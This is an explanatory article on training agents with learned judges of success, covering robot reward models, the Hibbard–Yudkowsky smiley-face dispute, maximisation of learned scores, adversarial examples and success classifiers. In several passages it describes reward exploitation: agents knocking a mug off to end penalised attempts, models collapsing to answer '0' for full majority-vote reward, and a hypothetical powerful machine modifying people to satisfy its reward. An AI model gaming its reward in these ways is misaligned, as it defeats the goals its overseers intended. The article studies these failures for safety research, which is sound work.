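# Learning from a judge of success: training an agent on the verdicts of a learned discriminator

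## The agent, the judge and the label that is replaced

Learning from a judge of success is a way to train a machine on a task without having a person mark every attempt. One system, the agent, attempts the task. A second system, the judge, takes a record of the attempt and returns a verdict on whether it succeeded. The verdict becomes a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to get higher rewards on later attempts. The judge is also trained by machine learning, so nobody has to write a formula for success or look at most of the attempts. Researchers have used this method on simulated robots, real robot arms and language models. Other names for the judge include reward model, success detector and verifier.

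*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task, built in a physics simulator, in which a robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a set. The judge, a model named Robometer, receives the instruction and eight frames from a camera recording of each attempt. It returns a probability that the task is complete at the last frame. A cut-off, for example at 0.5, turns that probability into a yes or no.

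### Once round the loop

The robot attempts the task using its policy, the rule that turns current observations into the next few movements. The judge then scores a recording of the attempt, and in the drawer task this score is used directly as the reward. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's 251.7 million parameters to make movements from high-scoring attempts somewhat more probable and those from low-scoring attempts somewhat less probable. The robot uses the updated policy for the next batch of attempts. Luo and colleagues ran 40 rounds of 126 attempts, 5,040 in all, and left the judge unchanged. Their starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts, and training on Robometer's scores added about 10 percentage points.

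This is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at whatever earns reward. In the notation of Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, the aim is to find the policy π with the highest value of

$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, 𝔼 is the average over the attempts the policy produces, and γ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A judge of success often gives a reward only once, at the end of the attempt, so the sum has a single term. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.70 at step 35 and about 0.49 at step 70.

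If we ignore the discount, a policy that pulls the middle handle in 20 of 100 attempts, earning 1 each time and 0 otherwise, has an average reward of 0.20. Each pull on the middle handle earned 0.80 more than the average and every other attempt earned 0.20 less, so the update makes that pull more likely, even though no one has shown the robot how to open a drawer. If the next 100 attempts include 30 such pulls, the average rises to 0.30.

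The simplest way to turn a verdict into a reward is to give 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward can also be the judge's probability of a yes, as with Robometer here, or a grade. Lee and colleagues compared several conversions on three simulated tasks. Agents did significantly worse with a learned judge that returned yes or no than with one that graded progress. Agents with the graded judges did nearly as well as those given the simulator's own yes or no, so the yes-or-no format itself was not the problem. Lee and colleagues think a useful measure of progress is easier for a model to learn than a useful measure of success.

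### How to score a judge

A judge that returns yes or no is a classifier, a learned function that sorts its inputs into classes. With the cut-off at 0.5, a recording that scores 0.83 lands among the successes and one that scores 0.31 among the failures. Its errors are of two kinds. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge passes, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it rejects. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts and opens the drawer in 20 of them:

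| | Judge returns yes | Judge returns no |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer opened (20) | 16 | 4 (false negatives) |
| Drawer not opened (80) | 8 (false positives) | 72 |

The judge is right 88 times out of 100, but a judge with no camera that always returned "no" would be right 80 times, because 80 of the 100 attempts are failures. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on successes (16 of 20, or 0.80) and on failures (72 of 80, or 0.90), which gives 0.85. The judge without a camera gets 0 on successes and 1 on failures, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing.

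Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) report balanced accuracy for this reason in *FailBench*. They gave 13 judges the instruction and recording for each attempt and asked whether the attempt succeeded. Over 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, the best judge's balanced accuracy averaged 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four.

The table also shows how many of the attempts the judge passed were failures, which matters more for training the agent than either accuracy figure. The judge passed 24 attempts and 8 of them were failures, so a third of the reward went to behaviour that did not open the drawer. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so a false positive trains the agent to repeat a failure, while a false negative withholds reward from behaviour worth repeating.

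AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so it doesn't require a cut-off. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and three failures score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.50. Robometer reached 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task.

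### What the judge saves

A person who needed ten seconds per attempt would take 14 hours to check the 5,040 attempts in one drawer run. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a judge that takes 0.26 seconds per attempt on a single graphics processor and costs about $0.19 per thousand verdicts, not counting the cost of handling the video. At that rate, judging the same 5,040 attempts would take about 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

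Lee and colleagues tested how much an agent loses when a learned judge replaces a person. They trained a real robot arm to pull out a drawer, once with a person rewarding each success and once with their own judge, RoboReward. The arm's success rate rose from 10% to 90% with the person and to 80% with the judge. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, it rose from 5% to 75% with the person and to 50% with the judge. Each figure rests on 20 trials, so the gap on the drawer task is two trials and could easily be chance, while the gap on the monkey task is five.

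*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the judge in the drawer example, raised a real arm's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training, during which people only reset the scene. With RoboReward as the judge, the same arm reached 55%. Each team was testing its own product, so the ranking calls for some caution, but there is little reason to doubt that an arm can improve a great deal by training on a judge's verdicts.

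The method still depends on labels, since RoboReward learned from about 45,000 graded examples. It saves labelling because those examples were graded only once and included neither of the two real tasks.

The demonstration that people still cite is earlier and much smaller. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no ready-made reward. A person watched pairs of clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained with the network's output as its reward. These steps ran in parallel, so while the robot practised, the person compared new clips from its practice and the network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. After about 900 comparisons, which took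 less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

Alongside that hour, the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. The formula worked, though they thought the result less elegant. They made the backflip comparisons themselves. For most of the standard benchmark tasks they hired contractors, who had only a one- or two-sentence description of the goal. Across these tasks, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

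*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a research programme. Reward modelling separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the agent does. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves. The paper notes an exception for tasks whose whole outcome is a yes or a no, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation.

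### What the judge is not

Four other things in this field do work that resembles the judge's, and the names do not help.

A ground-truth check establishes success without a learned judge. In the drawer task, the simulator records the position of every joint, and an attempt succeeds if the middle drawer has opened by at least 54 mm. Robometer's only input is the pictures. Outside a simulator, a ground-truth check needs a sensor or a careful person, which is why people want learned judges. But such a check is also the only way to find out when a judge is wrong.

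A model of human preferences compares two attempts. The network behind the backflip was one. It gave each moment of a clip a predicted reward, and the researchers trained it so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 came out as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Nothing in the formula fixes a level at which the task counts as done. Of two attempts that both leave the drawer shut, a preference model can rank one well above the other, whereas a judge of success should reject both. An agent can train on either output, which is why a single word, "reward", covers the two. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods for robots by the question that each output answers, and they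 keep "is the task done?" apart from "which execution is better?".

Many reinforcement learners also contain a value function, or "critic", which estimates how much more reward the current policy will collect. Suppose the gripper has closed on the middle handle, the drawer is still shut, and the policy opens it from there seven times in ten. The value is then 0.7, ignoring the discount, while the correct verdict on the scene is no. The value function is trained on the judge's rewards, so it also learns the judge's mistakes. In the title *CriticHack*, however, "critic" refers to the judge.

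In imitation learning, the agent learns to copy demonstrations, including the movements, without reasoning about outcomes. Stanford CS 224R's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, reports a robot experiment with 50 demonstrations in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a classifier, which took the final states of the same demonstrations as its examples of success, reached 62%. The robot trained by reinforcement learning had the demonstrations in its memory from the start and also practised, so not all of the difference is due to the judge.

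### Where the judge gets its standard

A recording of a drawer contains nothing that marks it as a success, so the standard for success has to come from one of four outside sources.

The most direct option is a set of success examples, such as photographs of the middle drawer open, which show the finished task but not how to do it. The method in the Stanford slides is to collect states where the task is done and states where it is not, train a classifier to separate them, and run reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

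Labelled attempts carry more information, because a recording with an outcome attached can show how things go wrong. But most robot recordings in public collections are demonstrations that worked. Lee and colleagues made failures from them by keeping the video and changing the instruction, or by cutting the video off before the task was finished. The choice of failures matters because, as Liang and colleagues point out in their survey, a judge can reject only the failed endings that its negative examples cover. If every failure in the training set stops short, the judge has not been trained on a drawer that opens fully and then slides shut.

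Pretraining can supply the standard without any attempts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has already learned a lot about drawers and the word "open". A user can show it the recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. In practice, pretraining is combined with labelled attempts. RoboJev began as a pretrained vision-language model, and Chen trained it further on 52,598 records of attempts. Other pretrained models, which had to agree with one another, supplied the labels for about 10,000 of those records, rather than people.

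The last source is agreement among the agent's own answers, which so far is used mainly with language models. *TTRL* (2025) samples many answers to one question, treats the most common as correct without checking it against any outside standard, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. If five answers out of eight are "12" and the truth is "15", those five get the reward and any answer of "15" gets nothing. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small language model trained on science questions came to give the final answer "0" to every problem. Because all its answers agreed, it received full reward, even when its own working contained the correct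 result. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some majority errors cannot in general be found or corrected without outside supervision.

### Two questions for any judge

Balanced accuracy and AUROC measure whether a judge is right about the attempts on which it is tested. This is useful to know, since Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 in simulation between a judge's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the agent trained on its verdicts. But the score depends on the test set as well as the judge. RoboJev scores 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings of a robot model that was in its training data, and 78.2% on recordings from laboratories and robots that were not.

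A test set drawn up beforehand cannot show whether the judge will be right about the attempts that training produces, because training moves the agent toward whatever the judge scores highly. The Stanford slides warn that the agent may find states that were not in the classifier's training data. It may also do more of something that was rare at the start. Robometer's score of 0.850 in the drawer task drops to 0.539 when the only failures in the comparison are attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Human judges can also be fooled, as they were by the gripper in OpenAI's post that only appeared to grasp its object.

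Christiano and colleagues encountered the problem in 2017, when they tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. A program, instead of a person, compared the clips by their true reward. In the video game Pong, relying on these early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never learned to score, so the rallies went on without end. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns, as they had done for the backflip.

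## The argument from pattern recognition: faces, smiles and backflips

In the drawer task, success has a definition: 54 mm of travel. Nobody can write a line like that for a graceful backflip or a happy person, though most people know one when they see it. The case for learned judges starts from that difference and has three premises:

1. People recognise many things that they cannot define.
2. Machines can learn to recognise such things from examples.
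3. A system that recognises success can supply the goal of a system that acts.

If all of this is true, nobody has to write the goal down. The argument predates machines that recognise faces well, and people have mostly disagreed about the step from recognising to acting.

### Hibbard's happy faces

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to know how to keep a machine far more intelligent than people from harming them. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the law that a robot may not injure a human being. He objected that laws are always ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he pictured a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes.

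He proposed learned values instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine, so that human happiness reinforced its behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The powerful machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values. In today's terms, the hard-wired recogniser is a success classifier, trained once and then frozen, with human happiness as the task.

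Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so his model was a mother who values each of her children.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticized the plan on a mailing list in 2003. He wrote that tiny manufactured mannequins with happy faces would satisfy such a machine, and that it would seem to work until it had the power to make them. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that any truly intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He added that the happiness in his wife's voice moved him but never made him think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

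In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that replaced the mannequins with smiley-faces. He asked whether a network trained to recognise smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face as a smile, and whether a superintelligence that used this network as its values would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the scenario contradicts itself, because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

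One of Yudkowsky's two answers concerns timing. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he pointed out that a young machine cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody ever shows it one labelled "not a smile". By the time it can make them, the correction comes too late.

His other answer, set out most fully in the essay *Magical Categories*, distinguishes telling two pictures apart from sorting them as a person would. Telling them apart is trivial, since a program only has to compare the pixels. Sorting them requires a rule, and examples alone never determine which one. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures measuring 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Yudkowsky imagined a training set with three smiles on one side and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car on the other. A rule that counts molecular smiley-faces as smiles and a rule that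 doesn't would both fit this set perfectly. Which one the learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit the same data.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. A network learned from 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, then sorted 100 new photographs without a mistake. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. He never traced the story to its origin and said that it might not be true. This kind of error is real, though, and a test set from the same source as the training data cannot reveal it.

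Hibbard's best reply was that people cope with the same ambiguity. They agree on most classifications, well enough to understand each other, and he argued that a machine would learn to agree with them too if their agreement reinforced its classifications. By then he had dropped the frozen recogniser. In the design he published in 2004, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another set learns how to act. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could now mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing.

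Events have favoured Hibbard on recognition. Current image models can tell a drawn smiley-face from a photograph of a person. Yudkowsky's count of possible rules proves that examples alone cannot determine the rule, but not that a particular learner will end up with a bad one. Large neural networks evidently learn rules closer to ours than the count would suggest.

But Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even if the machine counts as smiles exactly the expressions that Hibbard would. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, whereas a powerful one could force people's faces into permanent smiles, and its recogniser would still classify them correctly.

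Hibbard eventually found a version of this problem himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he still rejected the smiley-face argument but conceded that a machine rewarded for human satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. In 2006 he had asked his critics to attack a strong version of the plan, in which the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning as people change, and counts the dead as maximally unhappy so that it has no incentive to kill anyone. The 2012 objection appears to apply even to this version, because the modified people really are satisfied and the machine correctly classifies them as satisfied.

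In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) still held that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules and that machines should learn them statistically, but he changed whose opinion counts. In the later design, people at one time evaluate outcomes at another, so a machine gains nothing by altering the people who will live with the result.

### Faces without a definition

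By 2022 the argument had better examples. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, answered Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is "fragile". He argued that if a designer leaves one component, such as boredom, out of a machine's goal, the machine might fill the future with a single perfect moment repeated for ever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet systems that learn faces from photographs do not leave out noses. Almost none of the portraits on a website that generates them had anatomical errors, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. A person who lists human values from memory may leave out boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a system that learns from a great deal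 of data makes smaller errors, spread across all of what it learns.

Grace also asked how large an error would matter. She wrote d for the distance between the values people intend and the values a machine acquires. People's values differ, and one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection, so a range of values is acceptable and d need not be zero. More data should make d smaller. She named one exception, a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, for which d could be anything.

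The portraits are strong evidence that machines can learn a concept nobody has written down, in more detail than anyone could have written. They are also evidence against the view that a learner will miss whole components of a complicated concept. Whether a small average error is safe depends on what the machine does with the concept, and producing portraits places unusually few demands on it.

### When judging is no easier than doing

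Recognising something without being able to define it is useful for training only if the recognition is reliable and takes less effort than doing the task, as is often the case. A filled-in sudoku takes a minute to check and may have taken an hour to solve. Two large prime numbers are hard to recover from their product, but checking them takes one multiplication.

Judging can also be harder than producing. A computer can easily choose two large primes and multiply them, but nobody knows a quick general method for deciding whether a number is the product of exactly two primes, unless the producer also supplies the factors. Similarly, a programmer who hides a flaw in software knows where it is, while a reviewer has to search all the code. And to judge whether a summary leaves out something important, a reader needs to know the book.

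Judging success in chess can be easy or hard. A beginner can use the rules to tell who won a finished game, but judging whether a quiet move on turn twelve was good is about as hard as choosing a move. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky used chess to mock the idea of learned goals, asking why nobody simply trains a network on winning and losing sequences of moves and has it generate winning ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero came close to doing that in 2017. Its network learned from games the program played against itself, and a search guided by the network chose the moves. AlphaZero supports the case for learned judgement, with the large qualification that every game ended in a result fixed by the rules, and these results kept correcting the network. No comparable rules settle which of two military strategies or scientific theories is better.

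In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI described a generator-discriminator gap in language models, the difference between how well a model produces answers and how well it judges them. One way to measure it is to have a model answer each question several times and choose its best answer, then compare the chosen answers with single attempts.

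Suppose a model is right on 30% of single tries and makes eight independent tries at each question. If it chooses among them at random, it still scores 30%. If it always recognises a correct answer, it fails only when all eight are wrong. The probability of that is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so it scores 94%. If the model used its own judgement to choose and scored 45%, the gap over random choice would be 15 percentage points. Its judgement would help, but far less than the sudoku comparison suggests.

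Later measurements are mixed. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap widens steadily as pretraining compute grows. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), Peter West and colleagues found that models matched or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing among candidates or answering questions about what the models had produced. A more recent warning comes from robotics, where even the best judge in the FailBench tests made frequent mistakes on a question that a person watching the video can often answer at a glance.

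The ease of judging depends on both the task and the judge, so one has to measure it for each combination. Backflips and open drawers are favourable cases because they happen in full view and are over in seconds.

### The faciest possible thing

The dispute after Grace's essay was about what a machine does with a concept it has learned. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) objected that the portraits look normal only until somebody asks for "the faciest possible thing".

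Several machine-learning researchers thought this argument was confused. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, and training makes its pictures resemble the photographs it learned from, with each kind of picture appearing about as often as it did in those photographs. It does not search for the picture with the highest face score. Setting the noise to zero produces the generator's most typical output, which is an ordinary human face.

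The rejoinder was that all of this is true but doesn't help. People want a learned standard of success so that an agent can raise its score on it, which means the agent will look for whatever scores highest. Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most typical one. The right comparison for a reward is therefore a face classifier together with the picture it scores highest.

A toy example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a generator produces ordinary portraits, except that one picture in a million is a pattern of dark ovals that no person would take for a face. A classifier gives every portrait 0.94 and the pattern 0.99. On this generator's output, with a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier makes one mistake in a million. Now compare ways of getting a picture:

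| Method | Chance of ending up with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Take one picture | 0.0001% |
| Take 1,000 and keep the highest score | 0.1% |
| Take 1 million and keep the highest score | 63% |
| Take 10 million and keep the highest score | 99.995% |
| Search for the highest score of all | 100% |

Every row of the table uses the same classifier, with the same accuracy. Sampling leaves the classifier's one mistake as rare as it was to begin with, while maximising selects for it. Reinforcement learning starts near the top of the table, close to sampling, and each update moves it down towards maximising.

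Some of Soares's critics answered that nobody has to go to the bottom row. A designer can combine the classifier with the generator and ask for pictures that score well and are also fairly typical. In reinforcement learning the usual tool is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained policy away from the policy it started from. If π₀(x) is the original chance of picture x, s(x) its score and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty is

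$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{s(x)/\beta}$$

In the toy example, the pattern leads by 0.05. With β at 0.01, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so it accounts for roughly one picture in 6,700. With β at 0.005, the factor is e¹⁰, and the pattern makes up about 2% of the output. With β at 0.0025, the factor is e²⁰, and it makes up 99.8%. Reducing β by a factor of four is enough to go from safe to disastrous, and a designer who doesn't know the pattern exists cannot calculate where the boundary lies.

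A penalty strong enough to suppress the pattern will suppress just as strongly an excellent picture that was equally rare at the start and whose score of 0.99 was correct. This hardly matters for faces, because people want typical ones. It matters more for an agent that has to do something its starting policy almost never does.

This dispute is partly about what kind of machine people will build. Grace's comparison is fair if future agents work like generators, drawing plans from a learned distribution of good ones, while Soares's is fair if they search for the plan with the highest score. Alex Turner has argued that an agent need not aim for a high score at all. But reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts increases a score, so Soares's rejoinder seems right for that method.

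### Pictures made to score highly

The toy pattern was invented, but researchers have easily found real ones in image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a classifier labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed each pixel by an amount too small to see. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

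Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. A simple classifier might multiply each of the 65,536 pixels in a 256-by-256 picture by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability that the picture shows a face. Suppose every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, pixels run from 0 to 1, and a picture of a cat has a total of −3, which converts to a 5% probability. If every pixel changes by 0.01, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add about 6.6. The total rises to about 3.6 and the probability to 97%, though a person still sees a cat. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so lining them all up takes a search that follows the score.

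Anh Nguyen and colleagues came closer to the faciest possible thing in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, which appeared the same year. They bred pictures over many generations instead of starting from a photograph, and kept those a classifier scored highest. Many of the results were static or abstract patterns, meaningless to a person, and networks assigned some of them to familiar categories with more than 99% confidence. They then added such pictures to the training data under a separate label and trained a new network. With handwritten digits, a new search fooled this network just as thoroughly. With a larger, more varied set of photographs, the search was harder but still found some meaningless pictures with high scores.

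Some learned standards may not break in this way. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used a classifier trained on deliberately altered pictures. At each training step, a search found the small change to each picture that most increased the classifier's error, and the classifier then learned from the altered pictures with their correct labels. When the researchers started from a blurry image and adjusted its pixels to raise this classifier's score for a category, recognisable animals and objects appeared. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a machine can maximise a learned score and produce what the score is meant to measure.

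The search began from a seed that already had the rough colours and layout of its category, and it could move only a limited distance from there, so it was not an unrestricted search for the highest score. Robust training also protects mainly against the kind and size of change included in the training, and even then only partially. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best classifiers got nearly 100% of ordinary pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while their own robust classifier got about 74% right when an attacker could make slight changes to every picture. That was a record, after a decade of work on a problem they described as simple.

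The face and smile examples now give very strong support to the claim that machines can learn to recognise what people cannot define. They do not show that such a recogniser can serve as a goal, because a portrait generator does not maximise a face score and nobody built Hibbard's machine. Of the three examples, only the backflip involved an agent training on what a recogniser had learned, and a person kept comparing new clips throughout that training.

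## A classifier trained on examples of success

A user who wants a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster can put the mug there by hand, photograph it with the robot's camera, shift things a little and take another picture. A few dozen such pictures are enough to begin training a success classifier, the simplest judge that researchers use on real robots. Unlike Hibbard's recogniser of happiness, such classifiers have been used to train real agents, so researchers have measured how they work and fail.

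### From photographs to a reward

The classifier also needs negatives, which are pictures of the task not done. It is a neural network that takes a picture s and returns a probability p(s) that the picture shows success. Training adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{successes}} \log p(s) \;-\; \sum_{\text{negatives}} \log\big(1 - p(s)\big)$$

With natural logarithms, a success example that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes affect training most.

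A network flexible enough to reach the exact minimum would return

$$p(s) = \frac{n_+(s)}{n_+(s) + n_-(s)}$$

where n₊(s) and n₋(s) count how often the picture s appears among the successes and among the negatives. Three appearances among the successes and one among the negatives give 0.75. Real camera pictures almost never repeat, so a network has to generalise from similar ones, but the formula is still useful. The score depends on the negatives as much as on the successes, and for a picture that is in neither set the formula gives 0/0, which means that the data allow any answer.

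Once the classifier is ready, the training program runs it on each new camera image and gives the agent a reward of log p(s) for that step. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used this reward on a real robot arm. They chose the logarithm partly because it often rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to the goal.

### Three rewards from one classifier

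The same classifier can also supply the plain probability as a reward, or a 1 whenever the probability passes a cut-off. Suppose it scores the mug like this:

| Position of the mug | p | log p | Yes or no, cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it started | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| At the coaster's edge | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Half on the coaster | 0.60 | −0.51 | 1 |
| Fully on the coaster | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |

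With the logarithm as the reward, pushing the mug halfway gains 2.30, so even an agent early in training gets some guidance. With the probability, the same push gains 0.009, which is easy to lose in the noise of training. The yes-or-no reward gives nothing until the mug is half on the coaster, then gives the full amount although the task is unfinished. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 fixes the premature reward, but it makes the first reward harder to reach by luck.

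The rewards also add up differently over an attempt. The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of steps at which the task is done. The sum of their logarithms is the logarithm of their product, so an agent that maximises it also maximises the probability that every step counts as a success. One very bad step can therefore outweigh several good ones.

Suppose the arm must back away from the coaster to get behind the mug. An attempt whose three steps have probabilities 0.001, 0.6 and 0.95 finishes the job, and its log probabilities sum to −7.47. An attempt that stalls at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 never finishes, yet it scores higher, at −4.14. Summing the probabilities themselves ranks the successful attempt first, at 1.55 against 0.90. Summing the logarithms also ranks it first if both attempts run for four more steps, because each further step subtracts 0.05 with the mug on the coaster and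 0.92 at the stalled position.

### When an attempt should end

The last calculation assumed that the attempt continues after success. This matters a great deal because log p is never above zero, so every extra step lowers the total reward. If the attempt stops at success, the agent learns to hurry, which is usually welcome. If it also stops when the mug falls off the table, the agent may learn to knock the mug off, because fifty steps of fumbling at the halfway point give a total of about −230, while ending the attempt on the fifth step gives about −23.

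The plain probability has the opposite problem. It is never negative, so an agent whose attempts end at success loses future reward by succeeding. It receives a total of 30 for spending fifty steps with the mug half on the coaster, but only 0.95 for finishing at once. The simple fix for both rewards is to give every attempt the same number of steps and keep rewarding the agent after the mug is in place.

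A yes-or-no reward that comes once and ends the attempt avoids both problems, and the discount still favours quick success. But a single false positive ends the attempt with full reward. If a classifier wrongly passed 1% of pictures of an unfinished task, and its errors were independent, it would pass 63% of failed attempts that lasted 100 pictures. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring pictures look alike, so real errors cluster. Still, a classifier's accuracy on single pictures can overstate its accuracy on whole attempts.

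### Where the pictures run out

A classifier trained once and then frozen has a worse problem than occasional errors. Suppose that it responds only to the mug's position x along the table, in centimetres. The coaster is at 20, and all the negatives show the mug between 0 and 10. This rule separates the two sets perfectly:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 15)}}$$

It gives 0.7% at 10 cm and 99.3% at 20 cm. At 30 cm, where the mug has slid past the coaster and perhaps off the table, it gives 99.99997%. As in the tank story, test pictures from the same places as the training pictures would not reveal this error. An agent trained on this score would be rewarded very slightly more for overshooting than for stopping at the coaster.

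The rule also scores mugs too high on the near side, giving 73% to a mug at 16 cm, well short of the coaster. The boundary fell at 15 cm, but the data allowed it anywhere between the last negative and the first success. Near misses at 17 or 18 cm would have narrowed that range. Negatives from beyond the coaster would make the score fall again on the far side, provided the classifier is flexible enough to learn a peak.

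In this example, a state can fall outside the range of the training data in only one direction. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so it can differ from the training data in many more ways. The mug can tip over, the gripper can hide the coaster, or the arm can cast an odd shadow, and each possibility needs its own negatives. Singh and colleagues concluded that a user can rule out exploitation only by supplying negatives that cover all possible states, and no user can do that in advance. Which uncovered states score highly depends on the network's inductive bias, and reinforcement learning moves the agent towards any that do.

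### Asking the user during training

Singh and colleagues tested a remedy that used the agent's own practice to find where negatives were missing. At fixed intervals, the program picked the state since the last question to which the classifier gave the highest probability of success, and showed the user a picture of it. The user answered yes or no to whether it showed success. The program then added the labeled picture to the training set and trained the classifier a little more before the agent continued.

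Researchers usually label the examples a classifier is least certain about, those with scores near 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They needed to remove the false positives that the agent would otherwise learn to produce, which doesn't require a classifier that is accurate everywhere. False positives have high scores by definition, so in the example of the sliding mug, the overshoot at 30 cm would be the next picture shown to the user. Answering "no" would add a negative example where the classifier lacked one.

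They tested this on a Sawyer arm with seven joints. The policy received only an 84 by 84 pixel colour picture, without the joint angles or gripper position. The three tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and sliding a book into a shelf that had several empty slots. For each task the user supplied 80 success pictures and no demonstrations.

The comparison included a classifier trained without questions and a version of VICE, a method that retrains the classifier using every state the agent visits as a negative example. Each success rate below comes from ten trials. The number of questions applies only to the two columns whose methods used them.

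| Task | Training time | Questions | Classifier alone | With questions | VICE | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
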